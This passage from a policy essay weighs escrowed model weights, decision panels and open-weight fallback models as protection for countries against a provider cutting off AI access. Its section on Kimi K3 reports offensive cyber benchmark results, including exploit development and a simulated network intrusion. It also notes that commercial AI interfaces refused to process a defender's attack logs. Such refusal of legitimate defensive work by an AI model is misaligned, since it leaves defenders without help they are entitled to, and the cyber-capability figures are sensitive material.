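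Suppose a release would cost the provider 20, mostly in lost secrecy and future sales. In the earlier model, this raises its cost of a cutoff, c, from 70 to 90, and the chance of a cutoff, π, falls from 0.3 to 0.1. The beneficiary's expected payoff is then 100 − 160 × 0.1 = 84, compared with 52 from hosted access without the hybrid and 70 from holding a copy from the start. The 84 includes only the benefit of deterrence. If the released copy were also useful, so that a cutoff left the beneficiary with 30 instead of −60, its expected payoff would be 93.

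The deterrent works only if the provider believes that release would follow. If the provider thinks the chance is 50 per cent, its expected loss from the threatened release is 10, π is 0.2, and the beneficiary can expect 68 with the deterrent alone, slightly less than the copy is worth. The deterrent makes hosted access better than the copy only if the provider puts the chance of release above about 56 per cent.

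The beneficiary should have the encrypted file before any dispute, because a government can stop a delivery of several terabytes more easily than it can stop five key shares, each short enough to read out over the telephone. But American export rules generally treat handing over a decryption key as a transfer of whatever it unlocks, so key holders subject to American law might need a licence just when Washington was least willing to grant one. The agreement could have the licence issued in advance, as the Nuclear Fuel Assurance does, and place enough holders outside the provider's jurisdiction to release the key without the others.

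### Software escrow

Companies have used a similar arrangement for decades. A business that depends on another firm's software usually receives only the finished program and cannot repair it without the source code, the version that programmers write and edit. Under an escrow agreement, the software firm deposits the source code with a neutral company, which typically releases it to the customer if the firm goes bankrupt, closes, or fails to maintain the software as the contract requires. The customer may then normally use the code only to keep its own copy of the software working, and must keep the code secret.

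In the usual procedure, the customer notifies the escrow company that a release condition has occurred. The escrow company forwards the notice to the software firm, which often has about ten working days to object. If the firm doesn't object, the escrow company releases the code. Otherwise it keeps the code until the two sides agree or an arbitrator or court decides.

Software escrow works best when the software firm has disappeared and nobody is left to object. A provider that had deliberately cut off a beneficiary would object immediately. It would also have much more to lose, because a frontier model may be its developer's most valuable asset, whereas the source code of a bankrupt firm's accounting program has little value to anyone except its customers. A court can order a commercial escrow company to comply, but no court has comparable power over five governments holding shares of a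 key.

Software escrow is a more useful precedent for checking deposits. A customer may be unable to build a working program from an incomplete set of files, so escrow companies sell tests in which engineers try to build the program in advance. For a model, the key holders could unlock the deposited file inside an enclave and put the same questions to it and to the hosted service. Answers can vary between runs, but comparing scores on a few thousand questions would expose a badly damaged or much weaker model. The parties should repeat the test with every new deposit.

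### Certifying that the cutoff was wrongful

Somebody has to decide whether a cutoff was a breach of the agreement, a justified penalty or a temporary fault. An international body like the IAEA is the obvious choice, but the IAEA's experience shows how hard it is for a certifier to keep everyone's confidence. The Media Line's *UN Nuclear Agency Rebuffs Israel’s Condemnation* reports that Israel condemned the agency after it said uranium found at an Iranian site might have come from an old mine, and that Director General Rafael Grossi replied, "We never politicize". Iran Daily's *Iran's Cautious Thaw with Nuclear Watchdog* (2025) asked whether the agency under Grossi had become "a political instrument in the hands of powerful states". Complaints from both sides don't show whether the agency is fair, but an AI certifier would probably attract the same complaints as soon as it ruled on a serious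 case.

Pressure on the certifiers is a bigger problem than criticism. A provider with a frontier model is likely to be a major trading partner, and perhaps a military protector, of several of the states that appoint them. Suppose a panel of five needs three votes to order a release, and each member has a 20 per cent chance of yielding to the provider's pressure. If the members decide independently, the panel can order a justified release about 94 per cent of the time. If three members come from allied states that always yield or stand firm together, this falls to 80 per cent. With these invented numbers, the hybrid would still be better for the beneficiary than a copy, but a panel whose members nearly all depended on the provider would give it little protection.

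Another problem arises when a provider withdraws a model because it is unsafe. The American directive of June 2026 rested partly on what RUSI calls "a perceived security flaw", and nobody accused Anthropic's foreign customers as a group of breaking any rule. Under a simple hybrid, such a withdrawal would count as wrongful because the beneficiary had done nothing to deserve it, and the key holders would release the model just as its provider was warning that it was dangerous. The agreement could instead require the provider to supply a repaired version or an equally useful substitute within, say, thirty days. If the provider missed the deadline, the holders could release the previous version, as long as it didn't have the same flaw.

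### Provoked releases, old deposits and missing machines

Weights are a poor hostage by Williamson's test because the beneficiary wants them and may invent a grievance to obtain them. It could disconnect its own network and report an outage, or send requests that look like cyberattacks until the provider suspends it.

Independent test computers in several countries could show whether the service was down. The agreement could also specify that suspending an abusive account is not a cutoff, and give the provider a few days to restore service before the release procedure begins. A country that wants the model only for permitted work has little reason to provoke a release, since it would exchange a current hosted service for an ageing copy that it has to run itself. Provoking a release most benefits countries that want to remove the safeguards or retrain the model in ways the provider would refuse.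 Certifiers should therefore be more suspicious of a country that asks for the weights but turns down an offer to restore the service.

Providers can also weaken the arrangement by depositing only old models. If the provider would lose 5 instead of 20 from the release of a year-old version, c is 75, π is 0.25 and the beneficiary can expect only 60 from the deterrent. But mistakenly releasing an old model is less dangerous. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. The gap may be different now, but a wrongly released copy adds little danger once a public model can do the same things. A deposit about six months behind the hosted model might be an acceptable compromise, although a country that needs the model for cyber defence would want a shorter delay.

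A beneficiary without suitable hardware could not run the released weights. Woodward and Rogoyski advise countries to keep lawfully obtained weights together with the capacity to serve them, and the same advice applies to an encrypted deposit. If the provider hosts the model in enclaves on the beneficiary's territory, the beneficiary can keep using those machines after a release, provided it has the right to take them over from the operator. If the model is hosted elsewhere, the beneficiary has to maintain its own cluster in case of a release, and either leave it idle or use it for other work in the meantime.

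### Which mistakes can be corrected

Four mistakes are possible. The provider may stop serving an innocent beneficiary, or keep serving a guilty one. The certifiers may withhold the key to the weights after a wrongful cutoff, or release it when they should not. The provider can later correct the first two mistakes by restoring or ending the service, and the certifiers can correct the third by releasing the key. They cannot correct the fourth, because nobody can recall released weights.

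This is a good reason to require stronger evidence for a release than for an order to restore the service. Let H be the harm of wrongly withholding the weights, R the harm of wrongly releasing them, and p the probability that the cutoff was wrongful. A release does less expected harm than a refusal if

pH > (1 − p)R, or p > R/(R + H).

If wrongly releasing the weights would do four times as much harm as wrongly refusing to release them, the certifiers should be at least 80 per cent sure that the cutoff was wrongful before allowing a release. On the first day of a cutoff, a wrongful refusal does little harm because the service may soon return, so the certifiers should demand near certainty. That harm grows as the cutoff continues. Once it equals the harm of a wrongful release, the certifiers need only find that the cutoff was more likely wrongful than not.

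Although a stopped service can be restored, the beneficiary may suffer permanent losses while it is off, such as a successful cyberattack or the death of a patient. The provider can reduce these losses at little risk to itself by continuing to serve hospitals, emergency services and network defence during a dispute. An agreement that required this would keep H low for longer, giving the certifiers more time to decide whether to release the weights.

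### Who should decide

| Who decides | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The provider | It can stop misuse within minutes | It judges its own case, so it would hardly ever order a release |
| The beneficiary | The provider cannot block or delay a release | It can take the weights whenever it likes, which amounts to possession |
| A panel | It can weigh evidence and distinguish a breach from a fault | It is slow, and the provider can put pressure on its members |
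| An automatic rule | Nobody can put pressure on it at the time | It cannot tell why the service stopped, and someone may feed it false information |

An enclave that holds the key might release it automatically if the service has been down for a set number of days. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) suggests that using hardware to enforce custody of model weights could support verifiable commitments about access. The paper also warns that even the most advanced enclave systems depend on dozens of components, and that an attacker who compromised any one of them could expose the weights. The same weakness would make an enclave holding the key an attractive target.

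The events of June 2026 show how much the waiting period before release matters. Fable 5 was unavailable for 18 days. A rule that released the weights after 14 days would have permanently given away a frontier model four days before the government lifted its controls. A 30-day rule would not have released the weights, but it would give a country under cyberattack no help for a month.

Each step can have its own decision-maker. The provider could suspend individual accounts at once, since it notices misuse first and can reverse a mistake within minutes. Under an automatic rule, any outage longer than the three-day limit suggested earlier could go to the panel without anyone having to accuse the provider. A simple majority of the panel could order the service restored, but ordering a release of the weights could require four of its five members.

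The parties would also have to agree what happens if the panel fails to decide. If the key stays locked, the provider can withhold the weights by causing delay, either by persuading a member to resign or by disputing the evidence. If the key is released after sixty days unless the panel objects, the beneficiary gains from delay. A provider might accept release by default for a year-old model but insist that the panel vote before releasing its newest one.

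## How a weaker model held at home changes the choice

A panel may take weeks to decide whether a cutoff was wrongful, and the beneficiary's ministries need a working model in the meantime. The beneficiary can prepare by keeping the weights of a weaker model alongside its hosted access to the best one, so that it has something to run if that access ends. This fallback model could be an open-weight model such as Kimi K3, or an older model that the provider hands over under the agreement.

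During a cutoff, a beneficiary that has a weaker model at home loses only the difference between the two models. In the earlier payoff model, the beneficiary got −60 after a cutoff. Suppose the fallback improves this to −20. Hosted access is then worth 100 − 120π instead of 100 − 160π, so the beneficiary should join the agreement if the chance of a cutoff is at most 0.5, compared with 0.375 before. It would rather have a copy of the frontier model if that chance is above 0.25, up from 0.1875.

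These figures leave out the cost of the fallback. The fallback saves the beneficiary 40 in a cutoff, so it is worth 40π on average. At π = 0.15 that is 6, on a scale where uninterrupted access is worth 100. A country that also used the fallback for routine work would recover part of the cost.

A fallback may change the provider's behaviour too. The provider gains less by cutting off a country that can carry on without the service. If the most it could gain fell from 100 to 80 while its cost stayed at 70, π would fall from 0.3 to 0.125 and hosted access would be worth 85. But officials who would hesitate to leave hospitals without AI may hesitate less if they know a substitute will take over. If this also lowered the provider's cost to 60, π would be 0.25 and hosted access would be worth 70, the same as a copy of the frontier model.

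### How far behind open-weight models are

Researchers usually express the gap between open-weight and closed models as the time since closed models first reached the open-weight model's current score. Epoch AI used its Capabilities Index, a measure of overall ability, and found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed by an average of four months since January. The average gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. A lag of a few months can therefore mean a sizeable difference in ability from the best closed model of the day.

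A newer measurement gives a similar lag. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind on 3 December 2026, and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. In the spring, the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) had estimated a longer lag of about eight months for the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro. These estimates depend on the tests used, and developers can tune a model to published tests, which would make the lag look shorter than it is in ordinary use.

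The gap also depends on what the beneficiary can run. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* describes a September 2026 report by Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and advocates open models. Mozilla estimated the lag at 4.4 months. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, another overall measure, the best open model was three points below the closed leader. But the best open model that fits on a single server was 10 points below the leader, and the best that fits on a single processor was 23 points below. A country that has stored Kimi K3's weights but owns only one ordinary server has a much weaker fallback than the figures for the best open model suggest.

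### Kimi K3 on cyber tasks

When Moonshot announced Kimi K3, the model beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in one set of front-end coding tests, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). It did much worse at attacking computer systems.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together in July 2026. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers two tests. The first, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome and measures how far it gets towards a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent, while GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 24 per cent. But Kimi K3 never reached the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice on the target. The strongest closed models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

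The other test, "The Last Ones", is a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines. It would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 and GLM-5.2 reached step 11, while the leading American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the best closed models completed it in six or seven.

The institutes called the results preliminary. The model started with access to a simulated network that had no active defenders and contained a deliberate route for the attack. The estimate of Kimi K3's overall cyber ability comes from ExploitBench alone. The testers switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so a beneficiary using the versions on sale would get less help than these scores suggest. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. For a defender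 who needs to reproduce an intrusion, the practical gap between Kimi K3 and the American models may therefore be smaller than the measured one. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 in its defence when commercial interfaces refused to process its attack logs, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

Open models' lag behind closed ones on cyber tasks, measured in months, was shrinking until the middle of 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that recent open models performed like closed ones released four to seven months earlier, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. GLM-5.2 was four months behind on 70 short tasks and nearly seven on simulated networks, though AISI gives the networks less weight because it has fewer of them. AISI also warned that the result could not be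 used to predict whether open models would match the large jumps that closed ones had made in April 2026. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind. The tests differ, so this does not prove that the gap has widened again, but it gives no sign of further narrowing.

In Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, Kimi K3 solved some tasks in a difficult set on which every publicly evaluated model had scored zero at the end of 2025. The strongest closed models were still clearly better at sustaining a long operation and recovering from setbacks, and the remaining difference seems to lie more in these abilities than in basic knowledge of security.

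### Two suppliers and a copy at home

Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that organisations use at least two independent suppliers, preferably in different producing states, and keep an open-weight model as a fallback. They say governments should store that model's weights locally, own enough machines to serve it and regularly practise switching to it.

In practice, a country that wants suppliers in two different producing states needs one American and one Chinese supplier. If each had an independent 0.3 chance of cutting the country off, the chance of losing both would be 0.09. But the United States may make access to American models conditional on limiting cooperation with China, as it did with the Emirates. Having two American suppliers still helps when an order names one company, as the June 2026 directive did, but gives little protection against an order that covers the whole industry.

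The fallback should not depend on its developer's hosted service. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after it unveiled Kimi K3, because demand exceeded its computing capacity. A worldwide withdrawal could cause a similar shortage, since many countries would be looking for a substitute in the same week.

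Practicing the switch to the fallback model matters because software built around one model may not work with another. A ministry could move a few offices to the fallback for one day a month to see which tasks fail and whether the machines can handle the load.

| Part of the strategy | What it protects against | Woodward and Rogoyski's rough cost |
|---|---|---|
| A second hosted supplier | One company or government ending its service | No estimate |
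| Stored weights and machines to run them | All hosted services ending at once | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars |
| Adapting models to national languages and needs | A fallback that works badly for local users | Single-digit millions of dollars per model |
| Staff to test, adapt and operate models | A fallback that nobody can judge or run | Tens of millions of dollars a year |

Britain could serve a model much more easily than it could train one at the frontier. Its Isambard-AI supercomputer draws about 5 megawatts, and Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much. But 5 megawatts could power about fifty installations of the size Moonshot recommends for Kimi K3, based on the earlier figure of around 100 kilowatts for 64 processors.

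### In which futures a fallback is enough

Whether a fallback is good enough will depend on how AI develops. In *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Carnegie Endowment, 2026), Winter-Levy builds four scenarios from the speed of progress at the frontier and the "frontier premium", which is the gap between the best systems and cheap alternatives such as open-weight models. The scenarios are Chokepoint World, Tiered Access, Transform or Die, and Adopt for Advantage.

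Chokepoint World combines fast progress with a large premium. More computing power brings large gains, and the leading developers stop rivals from training on their models' answers. The United States keeps its lead in chips and has the ability and a strong reason to restrict access to its best systems. The table applies the fallback argument to each combination of the two variables.

| Speed of progress | Frontier premium | Is a fallback enough? |
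|---|---|---|
| Slow | Small | Yes, for nearly all work, and it stays useful for years |
| Fast | Small | Yes, if the country can replace it every few months |
| Slow | Large | Only for routine work; a copy of the frontier model would be much better and would age slowly |
| Fast | Large (Chokepoint World) | No, because the fallback starts far behind and soon falls further behind |

In Chokepoint World, Winter-Levy suggests that some middle powers' best option is to control something the frontier developers need. The Netherlands does so through ASML, the world's leading maker of machines that print advanced chips, but most beneficiaries have nothing comparable. They would depend on the provider's promise, or on a right to the weights negotiated before the gap opened.

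For general work, the measurements from 2026 most resemble the scenario of fast progress and a small premium. The premium is larger for cyber attacks, so a country's fallback could be adequate for its schools but inadequate for its network defenders. According to Winter-Levy, the world may move from one scenario to another, so a gap that is small when a country signs a twenty-year agreement may not stay small.

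### If governments restrict open weights

Governments could also end the supply of good fallbacks. In July 2026, the United States was reportedly considering limits on Chinese open-weight models, and American companies disagreed about them. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a letter that asked, on behalf of 179 founders and member companies, for rules based on a model's abilities, users and deployment rather than on publication itself. Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others then argued in a joint statement that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. OpenAI and Anthropic were arguing the opposite in Washington that week.

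China might itself stop the supply. *AI自主抗衡大國／多國布局主權AI 防美中牽制*, published by the Taiwanese outlet udn, relays a Reuters report that Chinese officials were considering limits on overseas use of the country's frontier models. Woodward and Rogoyski say Beijing could change its mind about supplying models if somebody used one to attack Chinese interests.

Neither government could recall weights that a beneficiary had already stored, but an American rule could stop American cloud companies from running them. A country that gave up Chinese models to keep Washington's goodwill would also be left with weaker models to choose from. By Raschka's figures, replacing Kimi K3.1 Pro with Amazon's Ergo would nearly double the lag.

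The effect of a ban on new releases grows with time. Suppose a cutoff lasts two years and the frontier keeps advancing. If developers keep publishing models that trail the frontier by four months, the beneficiary can stay about four months behind throughout. If they stop publishing on the first day, the beneficiary's lag grows from four months to 28 and averages 16.

An AI agreement could cause the same problem by accident. If it allowed the provider to keep training but stopped everyone else, the best open-weight models would fall steadily further behind. The agreement could compensate by requiring the provider to deliver readable weights of an older model. If the provider delivered each year the model that had been best a year earlier, the beneficiary would always be between one and two years behind.

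### National programmes and their chips

Many governments are already funding their own AI. According to udn, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, counted 184 government-backed programmes in 67 countries and the European Union by mid-2026, 41 of them added that year. But Woodward and Rogoyski report that about 70 per cent of the projects the think tank tracked had a foreign partner, and that four-fifths of those partners were American. The research firm Counterpoint found that 92 per cent of nationally sponsored language models were trained with Nvidia chips.

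Even the richest programmes depend on imported chips. The Emirates have reportedly invested about $148 billion in AI since early 2024 and produced their own open-weight models, yet they still use American chips under American export conditions. The European Union plans four or five sites, each with about 100,000 imported processors.

For a fallback, who operates the machines matters more than where their parts came from, because a foreign operator's own government can give it orders. According to Stanford researchers cited in *Sovereign AI promises independence, but often deepens reliance on US vendors* (Chang, 2026), products from Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI often leave countries dependent on American technology. Buyers gain more control over location and jurisdiction, but not over the underlying technology.

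Poorer countries may not have suitable machines. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, cites research that found public cloud data centres in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered the processors used for AI. Gomes argues that open weights are still one of the main ways for the other countries to gain some capacity of their own, because smaller models can run on ordinary servers. Such models are a fallback for translating documents or answering citizens' questions, but hardly for responding to a serious cyber attack.

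### Countries under attack

Much defensive work does not require the best model. Woodward and Rogoyski give the examples of sorting through logs, reviewing code and deciding which flaws to fix first. They nevertheless call a weaker model "a floor, not parity", because attackers may have a better one. A hostile state might have its own frontier model, and criminals can misuse commercial accounts.

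AISI describes the lag of open models behind closed ones as preparation time. Defenders with access to the best closed models can use that time to find and repair weaknesses before anyone can download a model that finds them. A country cut off for eighteen days loses a small part of that time, but one cut off for six months may lose all of it. Attackers could then use a newly published model to exploit flaws that the country's defenders never had the chance to look for.

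Some attacks leave far less time. Software makers often publish the code of a security fix before the update reaches users, and an attacker can study the fix to find the flaw. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.3 did this for six Firefox releases, producing attacks that needed a single click from the victim and cost roughly $1,000 each. A government can't wait out a dispute over access if attackers are exploiting such flaws within days.

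Suppose we change the earlier model so that one cutoff in four coincides with a serious attack, which leaves the beneficiary with −120 despite its fallback. In the other three, it gets −20. The average after a cutoff is then −45, so hosted access is worth 100 − 145π. The beneficiary should now join only if π is at most about 0.41, and it would prefer a copy of the frontier model once π exceeds about 0.21. The risk of attack removes most of the fallback's advantage. One in four may be too low for a country that expects to quarrel with its provider and be attacked in the same crisis.

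Better basic security would reduce this risk whichever model the country used. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that the AI-run attacks seen so far mostly exploited familiar weaknesses, such as default passwords and systems that nobody had updated. They think a country short of money would almost certainly get more protection from spending on these basics than from training a model.
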